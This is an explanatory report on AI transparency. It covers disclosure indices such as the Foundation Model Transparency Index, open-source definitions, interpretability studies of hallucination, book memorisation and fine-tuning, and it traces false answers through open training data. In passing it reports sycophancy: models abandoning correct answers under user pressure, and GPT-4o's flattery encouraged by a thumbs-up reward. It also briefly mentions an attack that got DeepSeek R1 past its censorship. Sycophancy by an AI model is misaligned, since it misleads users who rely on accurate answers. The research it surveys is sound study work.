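The studies by broadcasters, fact-checkers and election researchers support this defence. With no special access, they found missing sources, voting rules from the wrong part of the UK, and models that abandoned correct answers under pressure. Inspecting the weights would have been a slow way to find these errors, and a poor way to find those that came from a web page. Interface access is usually enough to find common errors and estimate how often they occur.

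Casper and colleagues are much more persuasive about finding causes, though white-box access would not always be enough for that either. For example, an outsider with GPT-4o's weights could have measured its flattery more precisely, but could not have learned about the thumbs-up reward, because weights do not include a list of the rewards used in training.

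## Surveys of disclosure: what developers reveal and how open "open" models are

Outsiders know about GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward only because OpenAI wrote about it. Many other facts about training also become public only if developers choose to publish them, so several research groups have begun to survey how much developers disclose.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language model inside a chatbot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies.

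The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company and its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern the inputs, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Each "yes" earns one point. Three examples are:

- **Instructions for data generation (inputs):** What instructions does the developer give the people who create its training data?
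- **Train-test overlap (model):** Does the developer measure and disclose how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports?
- **System prompt (use):** Does the developer disclose the default system prompt of at least one product?

Raters' instructions would help outsiders study sycophancy, for example, and the overlap would help them spot memorised test answers.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports that addressed each indicator. The team used public documents to write reports on another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers then scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time.

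Each company could then contest its scores or publish more information. This raised the average score by almost ten points, so the results partly measure how much effort a company put into the process. IBM, which scored highest, wrote nearly all its answers in the format of the team's samples.

### What companies reveal and withhold

The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The December 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, since papers from October and November 2026 rely on it. In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes images, came last with 14 each. Among the makers of the best-known chatbots, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

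Companies reveal least about their training data. Five indicators cover its size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether someone else could recreate it. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight of the 13 earned no points. Averages were also low for disclosing how people use the models (25%) and the computing used to build them (26%). Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and no company adequately disclosed train-test overlap.

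By contrast, all 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes to their models. Twelve also published results from tests of their model's abilities, which help to sell the model. Only IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues think disclosure is largely each company's choice, because IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed much of what the others withheld. But IBM and Writer may have fewer secrets that rivals want. The makers of the models that probably took the most computing to train disclosed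 the least about that computing, as one would expect if Google's concern is genuine.

### Did companies become less transparent?

Most of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49 on average. The five that left after 2024 had averaged more than 60, while the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5.

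The indicators also changed in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had used the same 100 as the first edition, but the team then introduced 55 new ones, altered 36 and kept only nine as they were. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for, so it could lose the point without publishing any less.

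Other changes made points easier to get. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind, and can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information. So it is hard to tell how much of the remaining five- or six-point drop is due to the new questions.

Some companies did disclose less about their newer models, though. Wan and colleagues give these examples, among others:

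| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens of training data | Nothing about the amount |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied the computing | Nothing about the supplier |
| Meta | The type and number of chips (16,000) | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number |
| Amazon | How it numbers versions and warns customers of changes | No versioning protocol, though its cloud service labels each model's lifecycle stage |

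The omission of Azure hardly matters, since OpenAI's use of it was already well known. Meta's omissions were more serious, and its score fell from 60 to 31. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing the model's training stages and objectives, which are among the first things a researcher would need to explain a fault such as sycophancy.

Mistral, a French company, fell even more, from 55 to 18. But the team had switched from an open-weight Mistral model to a closed one, and Mistral didn't write its own report the second time.

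Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, made a fairer comparison by applying the same 24 indicators, all about pretraining, to 41 releases with downloadable weights. They compared each release with the previous one in its family. The score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would happen about a third of the time. The average loss was also less than half an indicator per release. Some families had a clearer trend. For example, DeepSeek scored 6 for its first three releases, then 5, 4 and 3.

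There is thus good evidence that a few important developers now disclose less, but only weak evidence of a general decline. Companies have also become less willing to take part in the Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025.

### Open weights without much disclosure

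The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points in 2025, compared with 35 for the eight with closed models. The higher average is due to IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, so it may not mean that companies that release weights are generally more forthcoming about everything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models, averaged 30. All three scored below OpenAI, even though releasing the weights earns a point.

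DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed more than the large closed developers about how they built their models. Each scored 75% on basic information such as size and architecture, compared with zero for Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and each disclosed the amount of training data. They lost the most points on questions about use. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on usage data, impact and monitoring after release. This may be partly because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies, but both companies also run their own chat services.

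The type of customer a company sells to may predict its score better than its openness does. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Businesses take on legal and commercial risks when they build a model into a product, so they have reason to ask what went into it. Writer scored 72 even though its flagship model is closed. However, Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, and 13 companies are too few to confirm this pattern.

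### Rating openness feature by feature

The Transparency Index mostly assesses what companies say, while other surveys concentrate on what they release. The Radboud group's 2023 survey used 13 features in three groups: availability (such as code, data and weights), documentation (such as scientific papers) and access (such as an easy-to-install package). Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 follow-up, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, used 14.

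Their work grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which Radboud University hosts. The index has separate entries for the data behind the base model and the data behind the finished chat model. This matters because a developer could publish all its pretraining text but withhold the preference data, which can encourage sycophancy.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness is a matter of degree and has several parts, so it is more useful to ask how open a model is, and in what respects, than whether it is open. Their list of 27 August 2026 ranks 123 models by openness, most of them text models. YuLan-Mini, a small model from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo 3. The models with the most users tend to rank much lower. DeepSeek-R1 is 66th, Kimi K2.5 is 82nd, Llama 4 is 86th and Alibaba's Qwen is 118th.

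Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, comes last. The index lists Lumo's base model as undisclosed. According to the index's news page, Proton "sets a new record in open-washing". Another article from the index traces open-washing back to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source.

The European index and the Transparency Index can rate the same model very differently. In July 2025, the European index placed DeepSeek-R1 ten places above IBM's Granite 3.3. For the same two models, DeepSeek scored 32 points on the Transparency Index and IBM scored 95. IBM's answers came out after July, which may explain part of the difference, but its newer Granite 4.0 was still five places below R1 in the European index in August 2026. The criteria also differ, since a company can score well on the Transparency Index by publishing its policies, costs and customer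 numbers, none of which counts towards the European ranking.

Islam and Zaman gave 8 out of 24 points to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and 17 to the fully open Olmo 3. The table compares the two models on some of the indicators behind those totals.

| Did the developer adequately disclose… | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| the stages of training? | yes | yes |
| how it filtered and processed the data? | yes | yes |
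| the type and amount of hardware? | yes | yes |
| its web crawler and how sites can opt out? | no | yes |
| the mix of subjects in the data? | no | yes |
| the mix of languages in the data? | no | no |
| enough about the data for others to recreate them? | no | yes |
| the training code? | no | yes |
| that a third party has direct access to the data? | no | no |
| the overlap between training data and tests? | no | no |

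Olmo 3 got no point for third-party access, even though anyone can download its training data. None of the 41 releases met that criterion as Islam and Zaman applied it, so the result is probably due more to the indicator than to Olmo.

The other two failures also matter less for Olmo 3 than for Llama 3.1. Researchers can download Olmo's data to check its mix of languages or whether it contains a test question. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Llama. A "no" can therefore mean either that the developer hasn't written the answer down or that outsiders have no way to find it, and both count the same in the score.

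Llama also shows that later releases in a model family can omit information that an earlier one provided. For the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and gave each one's share of the training mix. Its later reports don't give equivalent information, although the Llama 3.1 report describes data processing in much more detail than the Llama 2 report.

### Should open source require the data?

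The word "open" means little without an agreed minimum. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tried to set one with its 2024 definition, but this doesn't always require developers to release their training data. They can instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover all the data, including any that the developer can't share, and say where to get the parts that are public or for sale. The label can also matter legally, because EU law exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

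Mozilla defended this compromise in a blog post, arguing that full datasets can be hard to share and that a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open work. For instance, a hospital that trained a model on patient records could publish its code and weights but not the records. Copyright can cause a similar problem, because a developer may be allowed to train on a text but not to republish it.

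Critics reply that nobody can fully study or rebuild the system without the data, and the definition promises the freedom to study it. Their position is the title of a thread on the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*.

The critics are right about tracing false answers. A reader might learn from a description that a dataset contains ten million forum posts, but not whether one of them gives the wrong dose of a drug or how many birthdays appear only once. A "substantially equivalent" model could also make different mistakes from the original. The data matter much less to a business that only wants to adapt a model, because it can retrain the weights on its own documents.

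Participants in the thread also disagreed about whether to grade openness. One told the Radboud researchers that their graded scores were helping open-washers, and wanted a column showing whether each model met the OSI's definition. He compared the scores to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s, under which the company let some outsiders read its code but kept tighter control than open-source licences allow. One of the researchers replied that such a column would be easy to add, but that few models would pass, and that very open models are useful for research and teaching even if they fail.

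I would keep both the pass mark, which makes the term harder to misuse, and the grades, which distinguish a model with one restricted dataset from one like Lumo.

Most leading open-weight models would fail even the OSI's more lenient test, as all 16 releases in Mozilla's comparison did. That result depends on which releases Mozilla chose, since in the same report its chief technology officer praises a Swiss model released with its data and code. It is also harder to tell exactly which test Mozilla applied because, below the comparison, it prints the ten points of the OSI's older definition for software, which don't mention training data.

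The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have OSI-approved licences but don't necessarily meet the OSI's AI definition. A licence sets out what people may do with the files they receive, but doesn't oblige the maker to release any others.

A Linux Foundation report (2025) compares releasing only a model's weights to releasing compiled software, because people can use either one without seeing what went into it. The comparison is a little harsh, since retraining a model is usually much easier than altering a compiled program. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) adds that the original developer's decisions then become everyone else's defaults. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so one undisclosed choice about training data can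 affect many products.

### What disclosure scores miss

A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is accurate. The Index awards points for publishing test results, whether the results are good or bad. It also weights every indicator equally, so disclosing a chart of how staff are organised counts as much as disclosing the sources of licensed data.

A point for disclosure doesn't mean that the company's statement is true. IBM told the scorers that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. They judged whether this answered the question, but had no access to IBM's accounts. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what providers disclose about models after release, warns that a low score shows a lack of public evidence and doesn't prove misconduct.

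Published information can also fail to reach the people who need it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of users said that current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. System cards were familiar to 29% of users and 73% of builders. The sample came mostly from an online research platform and personal contacts, so these percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

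Users wanted help judging the answer on their screen. In a low-stakes example, 72% put sources among the three most useful features. For a health question, the share who chose a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. The biggest shortfall was in indicators of how confident the model is, which users rated as important but few said their chatbot provided. None of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators covers whether a chatbot shows its sources or its confidence in an answer. Confidence indicators would help only if they were well calibrated, because a badly calibrated one could make a false answer more convincing.

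Institutions are better placed than individual users to act on technical documents. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a model's documentation in its assessment. It argues that poor documentation shifts the job of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. A public body could use this assessment to reject a poorly documented model, which would give the developer a commercial reason to publish more.

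The Transparency Index has had some influence. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues also say that policymakers drew on the first edition for the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress.

In Bovens's terms, the researchers can question companies and judge their answers, but they can't compel a reply or impose a penalty beyond bad publicity. Companies can avoid some of that publicity by declining to take part. Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA did so in 2025, and the team gave them no score.

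## Experiments on open weights: looking inside a model and adapting it

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, but it released the weights, so outsiders can experiment on the model without Meta's cooperation. They can learn much less when a false answer stems from training data that the developer has withheld.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the network update. These lists are hard to interpret, because a single number can play a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list, x, as a sum of components:

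x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern that often matches a recognisable concept, each a measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. For any one token, most of the a's are zero.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues applied published autoencoders to Google's open-weight Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for components that were active for only one group. One component was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

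To see whether these components affect behaviour, the team added a multiple of one of them to the model's internal numbers (x → x + αd), a technique called steering. They tested this on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" component made the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 decline almost every time. Adding the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

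The added patterns, though, were about twice the size of the internal signal they altered. Steering that strong might change the output through routes the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, could check this because the weights are public. They first reproduced the original effect. Strong steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. They then set the "unknown" component at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its normal range. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. An abnormally high value at the same token raised it by 12 points.

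They also copied the component's value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. This produced only about 12% of the usual difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, and even that could be due to chance. The component can control abstention, but there is little evidence that it normally does.

A cruder signal, the average difference between the internal numbers for known and unknown names, gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value into questions about known names produced 89% of the usual difference, but the reverse swap, which should have made the model stop abstaining, removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the first swap produced 27% and the reverse removed 61%. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information and compensate when researchers alter one part.

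*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four models with one to nine billion parameters. From the fifth layer onwards, the models' internal numbers could be used to separate fake names from real ones perfectly, but steering along that signal barely changed the models' behaviour. A model can therefore contain the information that a name is fake and still invent facts about it.

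*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats these familiarity signals as a measure of how much a model was exposed to a name in training, not of whether its answers are right. The training text might, for example, mention a politician thousands of times without giving their birthday. Ferrando's team found another component that predicts wrong answers more directly. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it would rank them in the right order about 73% of the time, which is much better than chance but too weak to rely on for flagging individual answers.

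### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in single neurons, the small units that do much of the calculation within each layer. They asked six open-weight models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without abstaining. They then fitted a formula to predict from neuron activity whether an answer is false. With a penalty to keep the number of neurons as low as possible, the formula used at most 35 in every 100,000.

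The table shows how often the formula was right, compared with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia: selected neurons | Trivia: random neurons | Invented things: selected neurons | Invented things: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 62% | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81% | 61% | 87% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% | 62% | 72% | 57% |
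| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 65% | 96% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 56% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 68% | 97% | 70% |

On the trivia questions, even random neurons scored above the 50% expected from chance, so information about errors seems to be spread widely through the network. The selected neurons scored another 14 to 20 points higher, but they failed for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

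Next, the researchers multiplied the selected neurons' activity by factors from zero to three. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, trust a misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Increasing the factor by one raised these rates by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, which would link hallucination to sycophancy. They accept that simply turning the neurons down is not an adequate fix, since a model must also stay helpful.

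The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, and instruction tuning had changed them relatively little. This fits the theory that hallucination begins in pretraining. The comparison was possible only because the makers had released their base models as well as the instruction-tuned ones.

Nine months later, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested these findings on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. It confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict false answers, but altering them had only small effects. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%.

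This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to eliminate hallucination by removing the neurons. But the grading counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop may have come from extra refusals.

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. The method selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had close substitutes with strongly correlated activity. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different sets of neurons. There is good evidence that open models contain signals that predict false answers, but nobody has shown that a particular few neurons cause those answers.

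### A similar mechanism in a closed model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are secret. A group of internal features promotes refusal by default. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the refusal and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it replied quite consistently that he plays chess.

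The full study, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, includes an example that may help explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, although the model evidently couldn't recall his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A chat model may therefore invent a reference because the author's name is familiar, even if it can't reliably recall the titles.

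Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that it took a few hours of human work to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Che and Li investigated the same weakness in Gemma and found that it mattered a lot. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Che and Li's test on Claude 3.5 Haiku without the model's weights.

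Outsiders can instead look for the same mechanism in an open model. *ADAG* (2026) notes that separate studies found very similar steps in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B when the models were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Both first retrieve Texas and then its capital. This makes Anthropic's general approach more credible, but it doesn't test what the company reported about hallucination in Claude.

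### Finding books in the weights

Weights can also reveal some of the text that a maker used for training. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

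Here p₁ is the probability of the first token in the continuation, p₂ is that of the second token given the first, and so on. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For text that a model has not memorised, p is normally far lower. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, so that the model would reproduce it on average at least once in 1,000 attempts.

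This is why the method needs token probabilities. A researcher with the weights can get all 50 probabilities from a single run over the passage, but one without them would need about 1,000 requests to expect one match at the threshold. The test divides *The Great Gatsby* into about 27,000 overlapping passages, so that short novel alone would take about 27 million requests.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 70B with the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the text. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from a few characters of the first line, with some help at chapter breaks. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% at every threshold.

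An average would have hidden this difference. Both books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from that collection.

Cooper and colleagues could validate the test because they knew that Meta had trained Llama on Books3 and that Microsoft had not trained its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. When they tried one of the Books3 titles on Phi 4, the test detected only widely copied text, such as Bible verses and a quotation from Barack Obama. In books published after Llama 3.1's training, it detected only copyright notices and popular quotations.

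The results are harder to interpret for models whose makers don't disclose their data. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models had memorised passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but the passages contain famous lines that appear all over the web. The test can show that the text is in the weights, but not whether the maker trained the model on the book or on a page of quotations.

Closed models memorise books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages from commercial models through their interfaces. Those interfaces gave them no token probabilities, so they could count only the text a model produced. If a model refused to continue, they couldn't tell how much more of the book its weights contained.

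### The risks of retraining

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its own drug guidelines, hoping the model will learn them.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can backfire. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. One likely reason is that the training rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for.

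Later research supports this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In another study, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way that the unfamiliar questions in their training examples had been answered. This suggests that including examples where the reply to an unfamiliar question is "I don't know" could partly remedy the problem. But most of the earlier experiments tested questions that a model had to answer from memory, so the size of the effect in a tool that summarises documents is less clear.

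Training on facts that the model probably already knows is safer. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which this improved accuracy and helped the model retain what it had learned before. But this does not help a hospital that needs the model to know about a new drug. Putting the relevant guideline into the model's input is probably a better way to supply new facts.

An undisclosed training recipe makes all this harder. If the hospital had the training data, it could search them to find which of its facts were new to the model. With only the weights, it has to test the model on each fact several times and infer from the answers which ones the model had already learned. This is slow, and a lucky guess can be mistaken for a learned fact. The hospital also can't mix the maker's own examples of abstaining into the new training to help preserve that behaviour.

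Some developers have tried to improve open models cheaply by training them on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that this improved the models' style and their ability to follow instructions, but they still fell short of ChatGPT in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The people paid to compare the answers often missed these differences. Imitation can therefore make a weak model sound like a strong one without giving it the same knowledge, which makes its false answers more convincing. Gekhman and colleagues' result suggests that imitation could also make false answers more frequent, because the stronger model's answers will contain many facts new to the weaker one.

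The 2023 experiments are weak evidence about what imitation could do now. The imitation models started from Meta's first LLaMA, which was much less capable than ChatGPT, and leading open-weight models have since come within a few months of the best closed models. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a developer with a base model as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behaviour, and they considered better base models more promising for open developers than imitation.

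### Fine-tuning through a vendor

Some makers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. Typically, the customer uploads examples or a rule for grading answers, and the maker trains a private version of the model and keeps it on its own servers. The table compares what these services usually allow with what a customer can do with open weights.

| What the customer wants to do | Vendor's service | Open weights |
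|---|---|---|
| Change the tone, format or handling of a narrow task | yes | yes |
| Choose the training method | from the vendor's options | yes |
| Measure or alter internal features | no | yes |
| Remove the vendor's filters | usually not | yes |
| Train on records that must not leave the building | usually not | yes |
| Keep the model after the vendor withdraws it | no | yes |
| See what the maker trained it on | no | only if the maker also releases the data |

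A vendor's service may well be the better choice for a company that wants a consistent house style and has no machine-learning staff. Teaching a model new facts is risky either way, but a customer with access to the weights has more ways to detect any damage. For instance, it can compare the probabilities of individual answers before and after training, or check whether an internal signal of uncertainty still works.

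The difference matters most when the customer wants something the maker would not offer. A Chinese company is unlikely to sell a service that removes political censorship from its model, but it can't stop others from removing it once it has released the weights under a permissive licence.

### R1 1776

DeepSeek's R1 avoids many subjects politically sensitive in China. The American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about them and released the new weights in February 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of the Declaration of Independence.

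*R1dacted* (2025) reports an independent test on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. The retrained model, R1 1776, showed none of the original's censorship patterns on these prompts, but its answers were often wrong. One AI grader put their factual accuracy at 42% and another at 37.5%.

The original R1 had censored its replies to the same prompts, so these figures don't show that the retraining made it less accurate. Both graders were OpenAI models, which may have gaps in their own knowledge of Chinese politics. The researchers also tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's paid interface instead of using the downloadable weights. An earlier audit had found that Perplexity's versions of Llama behaved differently from Meta's published weights, so the results may not apply exactly to the copy that others can download.

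The same researchers devised an attack that made the unmodified R1 reason about the forbidden subjects. Under this attack, only 2% of its outputs still showed signs of censorship. Much of the censorship was therefore probably a learned tendency not to answer, which further training could remove.

It is much harder to find out why R1 1776 gets so many of these answers wrong. DeepSeek's pretraining text may have contained little accurate material on the subjects, or its instruction tuning may have taught the official version of events. Perplexity's retraining may also have taught the model to guess. DeepSeek also published R1's base model, so researchers could ask it the same questions, and any errors it made would probably come from pretraining. But without the training data, they couldn't trace those errors to particular documents or learn whether DeepSeek had filtered out documents that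 would have corrected them.

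## Experiments on open training data: tracing answers to their sources

Unlike DeepSeek, a few projects publish their models' training data, so researchers can trace an answer to documents that may have caused it. They can also check whether a model makes more mistakes about facts that rarely appear in its training data.

### What fully open projects release

Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, is one of the most complete releases. Ettinger and colleagues published the pretraining data as a "pool" of nine trillion tokens of cleaned text and a "mix", the selection the model trained on, including any repeats. Outsiders can compare the two to see what the team left out or used more than once. Ai2 also released the examples and preference pairs for instruction tuning, the training logs, and its programs for removing duplicates and finding leaked test questions. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added five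 much smaller base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with limited computing power (*Introducing Olmicro*).

The Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. Version 1.5 followed in October 2026, after further training that included images and sound. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) link to a public list of every dataset with its version and licence, and they publish the preference pairs and the instructions for the AI judge that scored the answers. An outsider could use the pairs and instructions to check whether the training rewarded flattery. The report also describes mistakes. For example, the first attempt to train the smaller model silently left out much of the English web text, mathematics and code because the files were scattered across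 staff members' folders, and the team had to start again.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Apertus's developers apply these requests retroactively. For the first version, the Swiss AI Initiative checked sites' January 2025 rules and removed the blocked content from crawls going back to 2013. This reduced the English tokens by about 8% and the multilingual ones by 4%. If a site's robots.txt was unavailable, the site's text stayed in the data.

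That default greatly affects how much data is left. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues found that excluding only the sites that had opted out would remove about 2% of the data, while keeping only the sites that appear in a database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%.

### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, behind the largest OLMo 2 model:

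1. From each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside a longer match, continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the rarest runs. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
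4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

To measure rarity, the tool multiplies the frequencies of a run's tokens. A run of two common tokens that each make up 2% of the data scores 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. A run of five tokens that each make up 0.01% scores 10⁻²⁰, so the tool would keep it ahead of the two-token run. This favours long runs with unusual words over stock phrases.

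The first step would be too slow if the tool had to read all the data each time, so Ai2 prepares an index called a suffix array. It has an entry for every position in the data, and each entry stands for the text that starts there. The entries are in alphabetical order, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other, as in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens. If the full phrase isn't there, the closest match is next to where it would have been, so one lookup also finds the longest partial match.

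In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.5 seconds on average. The documents it returns are often only loosely relevant. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the top-ranked document 1.82 out of 3 for relevance on average.

### A false date and its probable source

*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes a false answer that Ai2 traced with the tool. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. A user who believed this might have trusted its answers about events in spring 2023.

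OLMoTrace found the same claim in the model's instruction-tuning examples. Ai2 then removed material containing knowledge-cutoff dates from the 32-billion-parameter model's instruction-tuning data. The training conversations for Apertus 1.5 also omit these dates, partly so that people who retrain the model don't inherit an outdated one. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study that used Olmo and found that the cutoff date a model gives often doesn't match its actual knowledge.

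The instruction-tuning examples are a convincing explanation, because text from before 2023 is unlikely to describe a model with knowledge up to August 2023. But Liu writes only that the model "may have learned" the date from them. Ai2 has published everything needed to test this by repeating the instruction tuning without those examples and checking whether the false date disappears.

### Why a match is not proof of cause

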